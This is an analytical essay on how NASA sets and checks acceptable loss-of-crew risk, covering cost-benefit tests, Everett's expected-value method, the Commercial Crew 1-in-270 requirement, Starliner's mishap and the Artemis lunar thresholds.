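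Whether that is grossly disproportionate depends on the multiplier. HSE's nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb in which costs may be up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones. The pod's cost would be grossly disproportionate at a multiplier of 3 but not at 10. The value placed on a life matters just as much. The department's range of $6.2 million to $20.3 million gives ratios of cost to benefit from 12 down to 3.6. HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis can never be the sole argument in a decision about practicability.

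Everett (2026), in *An Expected Value Approach to “As Safe as Reasonably Practicable”*, proposes a way to choose a design without pricing lives in advance. Everett, who also worked on NASA's earlier papers, starts with the standard formula for a mission in which any failure also kills the crew:

expected value = S × R − C − (1 − S) × L

S is the probability of success, R is the value of what the mission would achieve, C is the cost of the system, and L is the combined value of the lives at risk. A conventional analyst chooses a figure for L and picks the design with the highest expected value. Everett instead sets the expected value to zero, the point at which the mission is only just worth flying, and solves for L:

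L = (S × R − C) ÷ (1 − S)

The result, L, is the highest value the crew's lives could have before the mission stopped being worthwhile. Everett calculates L for every design and considers the one with the highest L to be as safe as reasonably practicable. He reasons that if life is precious beyond measure but the mission is still worth its risk, NASA should use the system it could justify entrusting with the most valuable crew.

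Everett gives no worked example, so the figures below are invented. They describe four designs for a mission worth $10 billion.

| Design | Risk of losing mission and crew | Cost | Highest L at which the mission is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 50 | $2 billion | $390 billion |
| B | 1 in 100 | $3 billion | $690 billion |
| C | 1 in 200 | $6 billion | $790 billion |
| D | 1 in 250 | $8 billion | $490 billion |

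For design C, the calculation is (0.995 × 10 − 6) ÷ 0.005 = 790. Everett's method selects C. A conventional analysis that valued each of the four crew members at $13.4 million would select A, the cheapest and most dangerous design, because the crew's combined value of $54 million is tiny compared with the differences in cost.

The $790 billion is a by-product of the method, and Everett does not claim that the lives are worth that much. He also treats tolerability separately, so C could still fail a safety threshold. D is safer than C, and a mission using it would be worthwhile for any crew valued below $490 billion, but C has a higher expected value at every such valuation. C is therefore the safest design that an expected-value analysis could ever recommend.

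Rearranging the formula shows what the method rewards:

L = (R − C) ÷ (1 − S) − R

R is the same for every design, so the method selects the one with the largest ratio of surplus (the mission's value minus its cost) to risk. Halving the risk is therefore worth up to half the surplus, however small the risk already is. If design A's risk were 1 in a million, the method would still justify spending another $4 billion to make it 1 in 2 million. Everett hopes to provide a technical basis for resisting "ASARP creep", the tendency to demand ever more safety as a project goes on, but his formula could encourage that creep when a valuable mission is already very safe. HSE's approach is more sensible here because it allows less disproportion when the initial risk is low.

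The method also requires putting a value on the mission instead of on lives. It would select B if the mission in the example were worth $7 billion and D if it were worth $20 billion. Everett acknowledges that the value of exploration is hard to know in advance and suggests calculating the best design for a range of values. That would be informative, but an acquirer would still have to choose. Astronauts on a less valuable mission could also get a less safe vehicle.

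Even so, the method can take the escape pod decision further than NASA did. The basic formula doesn't fit the pod, which saves the crew but not the mission, but Everett allows for cases in which the two risks differ. If they do, the calculation becomes:

L = (S × R − C) ÷ P(LOC)

If the programme's predicted cost is spread over 135 flights, each flight costs about $370 million without the pod and $393 million with it. If a flight's value is proportional to its payload and a full load is worth $1 billion, L is about $12 billion without the pod and $64 billion with it, so the pod is clearly the better choice. It remains the better choice as long as a full load is worth more than about $590 million.

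That result assumes that cargo is divisible. Losing 6,000 lb of capacity would leave the Shuttle able to carry 44,000 lb, which is too little for a 50,000 lb satellite. If the Shuttle exists to launch such satellites, the remaining capacity may be worth nothing. The acquirer therefore needs to find out what the customers would lose, which is easier to investigate than the value of an astronaut's life.

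### Cost, alternatives and self-assessment

If a duty to improve safety stops when the cost becomes disproportionate, a programme that is short of money can use it as an excuse to do nothing. Dezfuli and colleagues respond in the 2025 guidance that limits on cost and schedule "are not necessarily absolute", and that a design outside those limits might justify a larger budget if it is safe enough. In their procedure, the acquirer considers the safest alternative first and moves to the next only if the first carries an intolerable risk to the mission's other objectives. If no alternative is tolerable, the acquirer must look for more of them or relax the objectives.

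Starting with the safest design helps, because managers then have to justify each step down in safety. But the guidance permits a larger budget without requiring anyone to provide one. British managers have less freedom, because they must meet the good-practice minimum and apply the stricter test of gross disproportion.

A safety measure can be impracticable because of the time it would take as well as the money. After the Columbia accident, engineers estimated that fitting an escape pod to the existing Shuttles would cost $1 billion to $5 billion and take between 6 and 8.5 years. According to NASA, the idea seemed plausible while the agency expected to fly the Shuttle until 2020, but it dropped the idea after deciding to retire the fleet by 2010. This was reasonable, because a pod begun in 2004 would have been ready just as the flights were ending. However, each year of delay leaves fewer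 flights for an improvement to protect, so managers can make a measure impracticable by postponing it.

A practicability test also depends on which alternatives a team considers, and it is easy to pass when the team considers few. The escape pod example has this weakness because NASA considers only a pod for seven. At the Apollo-based weight of 1,650 lb per person, a pod for three would weigh 4,950 lb and leave a payload of 55,050 lb, which just meets the requirement with its full reserve. A pod for four would leave 53,400 lb, which exceeds the specification but without the full reserve. If a Shuttle with a smaller crew could do the same work, the conflict between safety and payload might largely disappear. Everett's method has the same limitation because it can rank only the designs supplied to it.

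Dezfuli and colleagues reply that a claim of practicability needs evidence of a "reasonable, sustained, and proactive search" for the safest practical solution, from the first concept study until the end of the programme. The search must cover a broad enough set of alternatives and include management and operations as well as hardware. They do not ask for proof that no safer solution exists, which nobody could provide. HSE offers a more concrete check, advising designers to compare the safety of their work with that of the best existing designs. Neither approach guarantees that someone will suggest the three-person pod, but a reviewer could use either to question why it was not considered.

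The provider has the most influence over the answer, because it usually proposes the alternatives, estimates their costs and calculates their risks. In the pod example, it also reduces the allowance for missed accidents. NASA first sets the safety performance factor at 5, for a programme already less top-down than the Shuttle's. The provider then claims a factor of 3, citing more participatory management and better oversight of subcontractors. The first reason appears to count the same improvement twice.

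This doesn't change NASA's result, because even with a factor of 5 the total risk would be 1 in 125, which is within the threshold. But if the pod saved the crew only 80 per cent of the time, as NASA assumes for a launch abort system, the total risk would be 1 in 104 with a factor of 3 and 1 in 63 with a factor of 5. The Shuttle would then meet the threshold with a factor of 3 but not with a factor of 5, and the choice of factor would depend on the provider's opinion of its own management.

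NASA relies on independent review of the safety case to catch such judgements. Everett and colleagues want the provider and acquirer to agree, before each phase of work, what the provider must achieve and what evidence will show it, so that the provider cannot wait for the results and then build an argument to justify them. Independent reviewers examine the plan before the work begins and the completed argument afterwards. In the 2025 guidance, Dezfuli and colleagues give this task to NASA's technical authorities, specialists who are independent of the programme. They suggest that NASA consider treating a refusal to endorse the provider's case as a formal dissent. A single official signs the decision to accept the risk, so that one person, not a committee, is responsible for it.

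Britain also leaves the first judgement to the organisation that creates the risk. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* makes nuclear operators responsible for managing their own risks, with regulators checking the result. If an employer uses cost-benefit analysis to reject a safety measure, HSE expects it to vary the assumptions and show whether the conclusion changes. For the escape pod, that check would show how much the conclusion depends on the 90 per cent success rate, the weight of the pod and the factor of 3. British regulators also have an independence that NASA's reviewers lack, because HSE does not buy the plants it inspects, while NASA's technical authorities belong to the agency that ordered the vehicle and is waiting to fly it.

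## Commercial Crew: the 1-in-270 requirement

NASA has applied its policy for station flights to two vehicles it does not own, SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Boeing's Starliner. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts with both companies, worth up to $6.8 billion in total, to develop the capsules and fly astronauts. Officials and journalists usually give the safety requirement as a mean P(LOC) of no more than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. Since 2015, however, the companies' own limit has been 1 in 200, and NASA has been responsible for reducing the risk further, to 1 in 270.

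### How the policy became a contract term

The 1-in-270 figure came from Constellation, NASA's cancelled Moon programme. Bergin (2015), in *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures*, quotes the minutes of a meeting at which NASA explained the figure's history to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. Constellation had first aimed for 1 in 1,000, about ten times better than the Shuttle, as the astronauts wanted. When its engineers studied the hazards in detail, they found this impossible and settled on 1 in 270, a forecast of what they could achieve. The panel doubted even that figure, but NASA said it was the best it could do. NASA then kept the number as the limit for the commercial vehicles "to keep an even playing field".

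NASA put the limit into a requirements document for commercial vehicles, first issued in December 2011. NASA's *SpaceX Commercial Crew Transportation Capability Contract* requires SpaceX to obtain certification, which is approval to carry NASA astronauts, for a system that "meets or exceeds" those requirements. SpaceX must also carry out a probabilistic safety analysis. A company that could not show a low enough P(LOC) would need NASA to waive the requirement before starting regular flights.

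Further studies convinced the programme that the companies could not reach 1 in 270 through design alone, mainly because orbital debris or a micrometeoroid might hit a capsule during its months in space. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document*, as revised in March 2015, sets the overall limit at 1 in 200, calculated without any help from the station, such as inspections of the heat shield. NASA undertook to close the gap to 1 in 270 itself. According to the minutes that Bergin quotes, it could inspect the capsule with a robotic arm or a spacewalk, choose a more sheltered docking port or shorten the mission. The panel pointed out that some of these measures, such as spacewalks, carry risks of their own.

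To reduce the risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 270, NASA's measures would have to remove a risk of about 1 in 770. The companies also have a limit of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry together, so a vehicle that only just met the 1-in-200 and 1-in-500 limits would have a risk of 1 in 333 for the rest of the mission. NASA's measures would have to remove about 43 per cent of that.

Inspection might achieve this if it finds the damage, because the crew can then wait for another capsule. For faults that would prevent a capsule from returning, NASA told analysts to assume that a rescue mission would be 97 to 99 per cent effective, and to allow for the risk of the rescue craft's own re-entry. But NASA had not finished planning such missions.

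Wall's *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (2026) reports that NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal watchdog, gives a risk of 1 in 200 for a 210-day commercial crew mission. The companies' limit for a mission of that length is also 1 in 200, and the same limit appears in NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017). The OIG's figure is therefore almost certainly the contractual limit, not a new estimate or a sign that Crew Dragon has become more dangerous. The division of responsibility explains why it differs from the 1-in-270 requirement.

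SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays* describes a 2018 letter in which three NASA officials listed documents that set the threshold at 1 in 150, 1 in 200 or 1 in 270, and agreed that this was "confusing". Matching each figure to the people who have to meet it makes the three easier to reconcile.

| Highest P(LOC) for 210 days | Who is responsible | What it includes |
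|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150 | NASA's leaders | All risk, including accidents that analysts missed |
| 1 in 200 | SpaceX or Boeing | Calculated risk, without inspections at the station |
| 1 in 270 | NASA's Commercial Crew Program | Calculated risk, after inspections and other measures |
| 1 in 750 | NASA's Commercial Crew Program, in the long term | All risk from a mature vehicle |

### Launch and re-entry

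Sources also disagree about the limits for launch and re-entry. In December 2010, Spaceflight Now reported a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each. In Boing Boing's *Requirements to be a space taxi* (2011), the programme's manager, Ed Mango, gave 1 in 500 for each. The 2015 and 2017 requirements documents give 1 in 500 for the two phases combined.

| Date | Limit | Total if both phases are at the limit |
|---|---|---|
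| December 2010 | 1 in 1,000 for each phase | 1 in 500 |
| December 2011 (Mango) | 1 in 500 for each phase | 1 in 250 |
| March 2015 and September 2017 | 1 in 500 for both phases together | 1 in 500 |

The 2010 and 2015 limits allow the same total risk. Mango's figures do not fit, because two risks of 1 in 500 add up to 1 in 250, which exceeds the 1 in 270 he gave for the whole mission even before counting the seven months in between. He may have meant them as separate limits that no vehicle could reach together and still meet the limit for the whole mission, or he may have applied the combined figure to each phase. Either way, when NASA judged the two vehicles, the limit was 1 in 500 for both phases together.

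The combined limit gives the companies more freedom than separate limits would. Mango wanted separate limits so that a company could not use a very safe launch to make up for weaker protection during descent. Under the 2015 rule, analysts calculate the two risks separately but compare only their sum with the limit. A vehicle with a risk of 1 in 600 during launch and 1 in 3,000 during re-entry would pass, although its launch risk would have exceeded the 2010 limit.

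### The 2017 warnings

In May 2017 the safety panel warned that both companies might miss the requirement. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* (Foust, 2017) quotes panel member Donald McErlean, who called the loss-of-crew estimate the programme's "number one safety-related concern". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had given a similar warning in February. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* noted that a vehicle could miss the target without being unsafe.

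If the vehicles fell short of the requirement, the companies could redesign them, NASA could do more to protect the capsules in orbit, or NASA could waive the requirement. McErlean thought a waiver was likely. He asked NASA to make any such decision formally, with a full account of the alternatives and consequences and a signature from the appropriate authorities.

A waiver would have been consistent with the 2011 policy, because a capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 250 would still have been well within the threshold of 1 in 150. But NASA would have been using its margin for accidents the calculation had missed to accept risks it already knew about.

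The companies eventually improved their estimates. Foust's *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* (2017) reports that by November both had done "a lot of redesign work", including sturdier heat shields, and had added parachute tests. NASA was also collecting better data for its models, so some of the change may have come from the calculation rather than the vehicles. *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements* (2018) reports that executives of both companies said in September that they now met the limit.

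McErlean said the requirement had led both companies to make their vehicles "considerably safer than they might have been", which is the best evidence that it did some good. He also said he knew of no area where a small amount of money would have made them considerably safer still. That is close to saying that the capsules were as safe as reasonably practicable, though the duty also covers expensive improvements that bring a proportionate gain. But William Gerstenmaier, then NASA's head of human exploration, warned that "blindly striving" to reach the number could produce a less safe design, because engineers might add backups that improved the figure but complicated the vehicle.

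### Compliance on paper

GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) found that NASA had no consistent way to assess the vehicles' risk of loss of crew. Different officials used different methods, so the risk NASA was accepting depended on who presented the result. It also found that one person held both a safety job within the programme and the supposedly independent post of technical authority. NASA gave the two jobs to different people in July 2018.

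NASA replied that the programme was ultimately accountable for meeting 1 in 270. According to GAO, the programme then documented that Boeing had met its contract's loss-of-crew requirement in August 2019 and that SpaceX had done so in March 2020. NASA certified Crew Dragon that November. GAO does not give the estimates or say which limit the programme used, but it was probably 1 in 200, the companies' own limit at the time. A vehicle could meet that limit and still depend on NASA's inspections to reach 1 in 270.

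Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (2026). This record is reassuring but too short to confirm the estimate. If the true risk were 1 in 270, the chance of flying 12 missions without losing a crew would be about 96 per cent. If the risk were five times higher, at 1 in 54, the chance would still be about 80 per cent.

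### Starliner's crewed test

Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024, almost five years after NASA found that it met the requirement. Several thrusters failed as it approached the station, which reduced the crew's ability to control it. NASA's Associate Administrator, Amit Kshatriya, later said, "We almost did have a really terrible day," as quoted in ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). The capsule docked, but NASA and Boeing decided to bring it back empty. Its two astronauts returned in a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after more than nine months on a mission planned for about 10 days. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, but NASA OIG says this took 21 months, partly because the reporting rules were ambiguous.

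Nobody died or suffered permanent disability, so the flight does not count as a loss of crew. It arguably counts as a loss of mission, for which the requirements document sets a separate limit of 1 in 55. NASA counts a mission as lost if it ends early or if a fault in the spacecraft means the crew needs another one. If Starliner had only just met the limit, its first crewed flight would have had a less than 2 per cent chance of such an outcome. One flight cannot establish the true risk, but this one gives good reason to suspect that the estimates were too low.

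Starliner's problems look more like underappreciated risk than unknown risk. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) quotes the Inspector General calling helium leaks, propulsion failures and parachute anomalies "longstanding technical challenges". Auditors traced them across two uncrewed flights and the crewed one. As with the Shuttle's booster seals and foam, people had seen signs of trouble before the flight that showed how serious it was.

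Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* lists three root causes from an independent investigation that NASA commissioned. One was that Boeing's propulsion design let hardware operate outside the limits it was qualified for. This undermines a risk estimate, because a failure rate from tests within those limits may be far too low for the conditions of the flight. The other two were that NASA managed Boeing too loosely to learn what it needed to know about the vehicle, and that NASA's wish to keep two providers influenced its assessment of the risk.

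NASA OIG adds that NASA was overconfident at first because Boeing had long experience and was using parts that had already flown. The agency also failed to use its contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, so it did not fully analyse simulator failures. An acquirer choosing a factor from the handbook's table at the start could have justified a factor of 2 by citing Boeing's experience and the proven parts. The investigation's findings would support 3 or 5. The table has no row for an acquirer's lack of knowledge about the vehicle it is buying, which may have been NASA's most serious problem.

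Starliner remains uncertified, and NASA OIG expects certification in 2027 at the earliest. Its next flight will carry cargo. In February 2026 the cause of the thruster failures was still unknown. According to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026), NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and carried out the investigation's recommendations. None of these conditions specifies a value of P(LOC). NASA relied here on engineering evidence, which Groen had expected to matter more than the calculated number.

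### The missing second level

Commercial Crew shows little sign of the 1-in-750 goal, or of the duty to keep upgrading a vehicle until it meets that goal. The requirements document describes its limit as "consistent with NASA's defined goals and thresholds", but it sets no stricter figure for a vehicle to reach later. The only known change to the overall limit, in 2015, loosened it.

SpaceX's contract has no separate item that pays for building safety upgrades. Under the contract, NASA buys development and certification, missions to the station, and special studies, which could examine an upgrade. Because the prices are fixed, SpaceX would bear the cost of any improvement that NASA had not agreed to buy.

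The contract does require SpaceX to learn from its flights. Before each flight, the company must complete its corrective actions and ensure that each risk has been reduced or accepted. Afterwards, it must send NASA a report comparing the rocket's performance with its models' predictions. These clauses should lead SpaceX to fix the faults it finds, but they do not require it to reduce the total risk to any particular level. A vehicle could therefore stay at 1 in 200 for as long as it flew.

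The goal has also faded from public discussion. Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts* reported in 2017 that the target had slipped from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 700 and then to 1 in 270. The middle figure may be an approximation of NASA's goal of 1 in 750. If so, NASA had not replaced that goal with 1 in 270, but a reader of the article would have thought that NASA had simply loosened its target.

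It is unclear whether Crew Dragon's estimated risk has fallen since 2020. The programme's finding that SpaceX met its requirement was a pass-or-fail judgement, and the Inspector General's 1 in 200 is a limit from 2015, so neither is an updated estimate. To apply the second level, NASA would have to recalculate the vehicle's P(LOC) regularly, publish the results and compare them with the goal.

A schedule like the handbook's would have tightened the limit only slightly so far. If the limit had started at 1 in 270 and fallen steadily to 1 in 750 over 125 flights, it would be only about 1 in 298 after 12. NASA plans to retire the station in 2030, so at the two flights a year that SpaceX's contract assumes, the goal would have made a difference only on a much faster timetable.

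In 2018, GAO recommended that NASA document what it learned from using loss of crew as a safety threshold. NASA agreed but has not yet done so. Starliner's delays have postponed the work, which NASA officials told GAO in August 2025 they would do after Boeing's certification review. At the time, they expected that review in early 2026.

### What 1 in 270 means in total risk

The 1-in-270 requirement applies to calculated risk, so the comparable figure in the handbook's hypothetical example is the initial requirement of 1 in 250, not the threshold of 1 in 125. NASA's actual requirement is slightly stricter. The companies' limit of 1 in 200 is more lenient than either requirement, although it excludes the benefit of inspections.

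Multiplying each limit by a safety performance factor gives the total risk of a vehicle that only just meets it.

| Limit on calculated risk | Total risk with a factor of 2 | Total risk with a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 270 (Commercial Crew, with NASA's measures) | 1 in 135 | 1 in 54 |
| 1 in 250 (handbook's example) | 1 in 125 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 in 200 (SpaceX or Boeing alone) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40 |

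All six totals exceed NASA's threshold of 1 in 150 for station flights. To stay within it, a vehicle would need a calculated risk of at most 1 in 300 if the factor is 2, or 1 in 750 if the factor is 5. With a factor of 5, a new capsule's calculated risk would have to meet NASA's long-term goal before its first flight.

These totals may be too pessimistic, because they apply the factor to the whole mission. The factors come mostly from launch failures and from the Shuttle, and the risk from debris depends more on a capsule's surroundings than on undiscovered faults in its design. If the factor applies only to launch and re-entry, at their combined limit of 1 in 500, and the remaining risk of about 1 in 590 is correct, a factor of 2 gives a total of 1 in 175, which is within the threshold. A factor of 5 gives 1 in 85, slightly worse than the Shuttle's final 1 in 90, though for a much longer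 mission. But Starliner's thrusters failed in orbit, so an acquirer could not safely assume that analysts had found every risk between launch and re-entry.

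## Artemis: limits of 1 in 40 and 1 in 30

NASA tolerates much more risk on flights to the Moon than on flights to the space station. In Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon, crews travel in the Orion capsule, launched by the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket. Near the Moon they will transfer to a lander NASA is buying, either SpaceX's Starship or Blue Origin's Blue Moon. In March 2026 NASA's Inspector General disclosed the agency's loss-of-crew thresholds for the first two landings. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives them as 1 in 40 for lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown.

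The limit of 1 in 30 for the whole mission allows five times the risk of the 1 in 150 threshold for station flights. If both landing missions only just met the 1 in 30 limit, the chance of losing at least one of the two crews would be about 7 per cent.

### What the limits cover

The difference between the two limits is the risk left for the rest of the mission:

1/30 − 1/40 = 1/120

This 1 in 120 has to cover launch, the journeys to and from the Moon, and re-entry. Lunar operations account for the remaining three-quarters of the permitted risk.

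New Space Economy, which summarises the Inspector General's report, says the lander is the largest contributor to the risk of losing a crew. Starship will stand 171 feet tall near the Moon's south pole, where slopes reach 20 degrees, but NASA requires it to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. Astronauts will ride an elevator from a cabin about 115 feet up, and they have no other way back in if it fails while they are on the surface. SpaceX is building backup mechanisms into the elevator and working with NASA on another way to enter. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* adds that NASA could not rescue a crew stranded in space or on the Moon.

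Current estimates put Starship within both thresholds, according to New Space Economy. But Starship has never landed on the Moon, and a threshold is supposed to cover accidents that analysts have missed as well as those they have included. The table applies the handbook's safety performance factors (total risk divided by known risk) to the limit for lunar operations.

| Factor | Total risk if the calculated risk is 1 in 40 | Calculated risk needed to keep the total within 1 in 40 |
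|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 80 |
| 3 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 120 |
| 5 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 200 |

A factor of 2 would be hard to defend. Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, describes both landers as completely new designs that must refuel in space, using supercold propellants that nobody has yet transferred between vehicles in orbit. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, also wants to land astronauts on the Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China does. For new technology and significant time pressure, the handbook's guidelines give a factor of 3 if the programme puts safety above cost and schedule, and 5 if it does not. Starship's calculated risk would then have to be between 1 in 120 and 1 in 200.

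The Inspector General compared the thresholds with a risk of 1 in 10 for Apollo and an actual risk of 1 in 70 for the Shuttle. Because the thresholds are limits set in advance and the other figures are risks assessed in hindsight, the comparison doesn't show that Artemis is three times as safe as Apollo. If an Artemis landing had a calculated risk of 1 in 30 and its total risk were three times as high, the total would be 1 in 10, the same as for Apollo.

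### Where the numbers came from

NASA headquarters sets a loss-of-crew threshold for each class of mission, such as a Moon landing. The programmes responsible for the rocket, capsule and lander then set requirements for their own vehicles to keep the whole mission within that threshold. NASA treats the threshold as a reporting level, so that programmes can balance risk against cost and schedule. The handbook uses the word more strictly, to mean the most risk that NASA will tolerate.

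NASA's earlier work on Orion suggests how it may have chosen the values. In October 2013, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel asked for a firm figure for the probability of losing the crew in the programme developing Orion and SLS. The panel closed the request in July 2014. NASA's analysts were also studying what level of risk was achievable. *Probability of Loss of Crew Achievability Studies for NASA's Exploration Systems Development* covers several proposed missions beyond low Earth orbit, typically when engineers had little more than a general idea of the mission. NASA used the probability of losing the crew both to measure risk and as a design requirement.

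If NASA set the landing limits in the same way, 1 in 40 is partly a forecast of what a lander could achieve and partly a judgement of how much risk a landing is worth. The 1 in 270 limit that Commercial Crew inherited from Constellation was also partly a forecast.

Before Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, NASA estimated a 1 in 125 chance of losing the Orion spacecraft, according to Wattles in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*. That is close to the 1 in 120 that the landing limits leave for everything except lunar operations, though it is an estimate for the spacecraft, not a limit on the risk to a crew.

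Accounts of the Inspector General's report mention no safety goal alongside the two thresholds. That would be consistent with NASA's current human-rating standard, since a first landing is not a repeatedly flown mission.

### The Artemis II briefing

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon without landing, so the landing limits did not apply to it. On 12 March 2026, two days after the Inspector General's report came out, NASA's managers finished their flight readiness review and briefed reporters. The reporters asked repeatedly how risky the mission was. Lori Glaze, the acting head of the NASA directorate in charge, said, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it."

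*How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon* reports rough estimates from John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team. He said that new rockets had historically failed on about half of their first flights, while a crewed programme that launched regularly might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. Artemis had gone about three and a half years without a launch, so Honeycutt thought the risk for its second flight was probably somewhere between those two rates.

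These figures describe failures of the rocket or the mission, not the loss of the crew. If Orion's launch abort system saves the crew 80 per cent of the time, as NASA's analysts estimated for Ares 1, a launch failure rate of 1 in 50 would add 1 in 250 to P(LOC), and a rate of 1 in 2 would add 1 in 10. Honeycutt's range is therefore too wide to show whether the flight would have met a limit such as 1 in 30.

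Honeycutt also doubted the models. NASA had calculated the probabilities of losing the mission and the crew, he said, "but I'm not sure we understand what they mean". In the models, micrometeoroids and orbital debris are the biggest single risk in human spaceflight, but he pointed out that the last two serious events had happened during the climb to orbit. He presumably meant Challenger and Columbia, although Columbia's crew died during re-entry. Two accidents cannot prove the ranking wrong, particularly since NASA made changes in response to both, but they are a good reason to suspect that the models account for debris more completely than for design mistakes.

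There was also very little flight data. Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, notes that Orion and SLS had flown together only once, without a complete life-support system. One success is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any failure rate up to 95 per cent. A published figure would have come almost entirely from models and judgement, and the public might have taken it for a measurement. Although Artemis II had no published figure, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon* treated the Inspector General's thresholds for later missions as estimates of risk.

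These are better reasons to explain a number carefully than to withhold it. NASA published such figures during the Shuttle era, and it gave the 1 in 125 figure for Orion before Artemis I, when it had even less flight data. If the uncertainty was too great for a single figure, Honeycutt could have given a range and named the assumptions that mattered most.

The four astronauts joined the review by video link and heard how managers had assessed Orion's heat shield, so they probably learned more than they could have from any single number. Members of Congress and the public had less information. Honeycutt said that he had given people time to raise dissenting concerns "and there were none", but this is reassuring only if people felt free to object, and outsiders could not judge whether they did.

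The Apollo programme shows a problem with keeping risk estimates secret. In *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk*, 1517 quotes an account by John Young, who commanded a Moon landing in 1972. While Young was training, his wife learned that a formal analysis had put the chance of surviving future Moon missions as low as 20 per cent. Young said that George Low, a senior NASA official, "never let anybody see those numbers". The analysis was probably far too pessimistic, which supports Honeycutt's distrust of such estimates. But because it was kept secret, Young's family heard the number without an explanation of its weaknesses.

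The best argument for NASA disclosing its Artemis estimates is that outsiders could later check them against experience, as analysts did for the Shuttle.

### What one successful flight shows

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, took its crew around the Moon and brought them home. GAO (2026) describes the mission as a success. However, one successful flight provides almost no statistical evidence that the risk is within a 1-in-30 limit. A vehicle with a risk of 1 in 30 would return its crew 97 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a risk of 1 in 10. Someone who thought these two risk figures equally likely before the flight should now put the probability of the lower one at about 52 per cent.

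NASA would need 68 flights without losing a crew to show with 90 per cent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 30. Artemis II did not test a landing, so it provided no direct evidence about the lunar operations that account for three-quarters of the risk the limit allows.

A single flight is much more useful for finding particular faults. Artemis I would count as a success in a simple tally because it achieved its main objectives, but the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) lists serious problems that engineers found afterwards. Orion's heat shield had worn away unexpectedly in more than 100 places. Bolts between the crew capsule and its service module had partly melted, and the power system had 24 faults, which NASA traced to radiation.

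Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the heat shield because the material was not porous enough, and that the pressure had cracked it. NASA kept the similar shield already on the Artemis II Orion and chose a steeper re-entry to avoid the heating that had caused the damage. Some former astronauts objected, but an independent team under Paul Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, accepted the plan. The crew's safe return supports that judgement. For the power faults, NASA relied on software changes and operating procedures, and the auditors warned that some risk would remain without a permanent hardware change.

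*'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports that the Artemis II crew received a warning of a suspected cabin leak 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. Victor Glover, one of the astronauts, said that if the warning had come five minutes later, it could have changed everything. Engineers can learn from such an event even though it is not counted as a failure.

### A goal for a programme with few flights

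The handbook's example expects a vehicle to mature over 125 flights. Artemis has flown twice, and NASA plans a third flight in 2027 and hopes for two landings in 2028. That would make five flights, one twenty-fifth of the number in the example. If NASA then flew twice a year, it would need another 60 years to reach 125. Only two of the five flights would be landings, which is less than one-sixtieth of 125.

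A limit that tightened with each flight would therefore change little. If the 1-in-30 limit tightened at the same rate as the total limit in the handbook's example, it would be about 1 in 32 after five flights.

The hardware may also change before anyone has learned much about it. In 2024 NASA planned to fly one version of SLS on the first three Artemis missions, a second on the next five and a third from Artemis IX. NASA has since cancelled some of the planned hardware (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). But the lander could still differ from one mission to the next. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will wait for test results before choosing between SpaceX and Blue Origin. If each company's vehicle made one of the 2028 landings, NASA would have only one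 such landing to learn from for each vehicle.

Some parts of the system could mature faster, because SpaceX has to launch many tankers to fuel each lander. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said the panel had been told to expect 22 launches per landing, though SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the number at 6 to 8. At 22 launches per landing, the rocket would pass 125 launches during the sixth landing campaign. At Musk's figures, this would take 16 to 21 landings. The tanker launches would reveal faults in the engines and tanks that the tankers share with the lander, but not in the lander's elevator, landing legs or life-support system.

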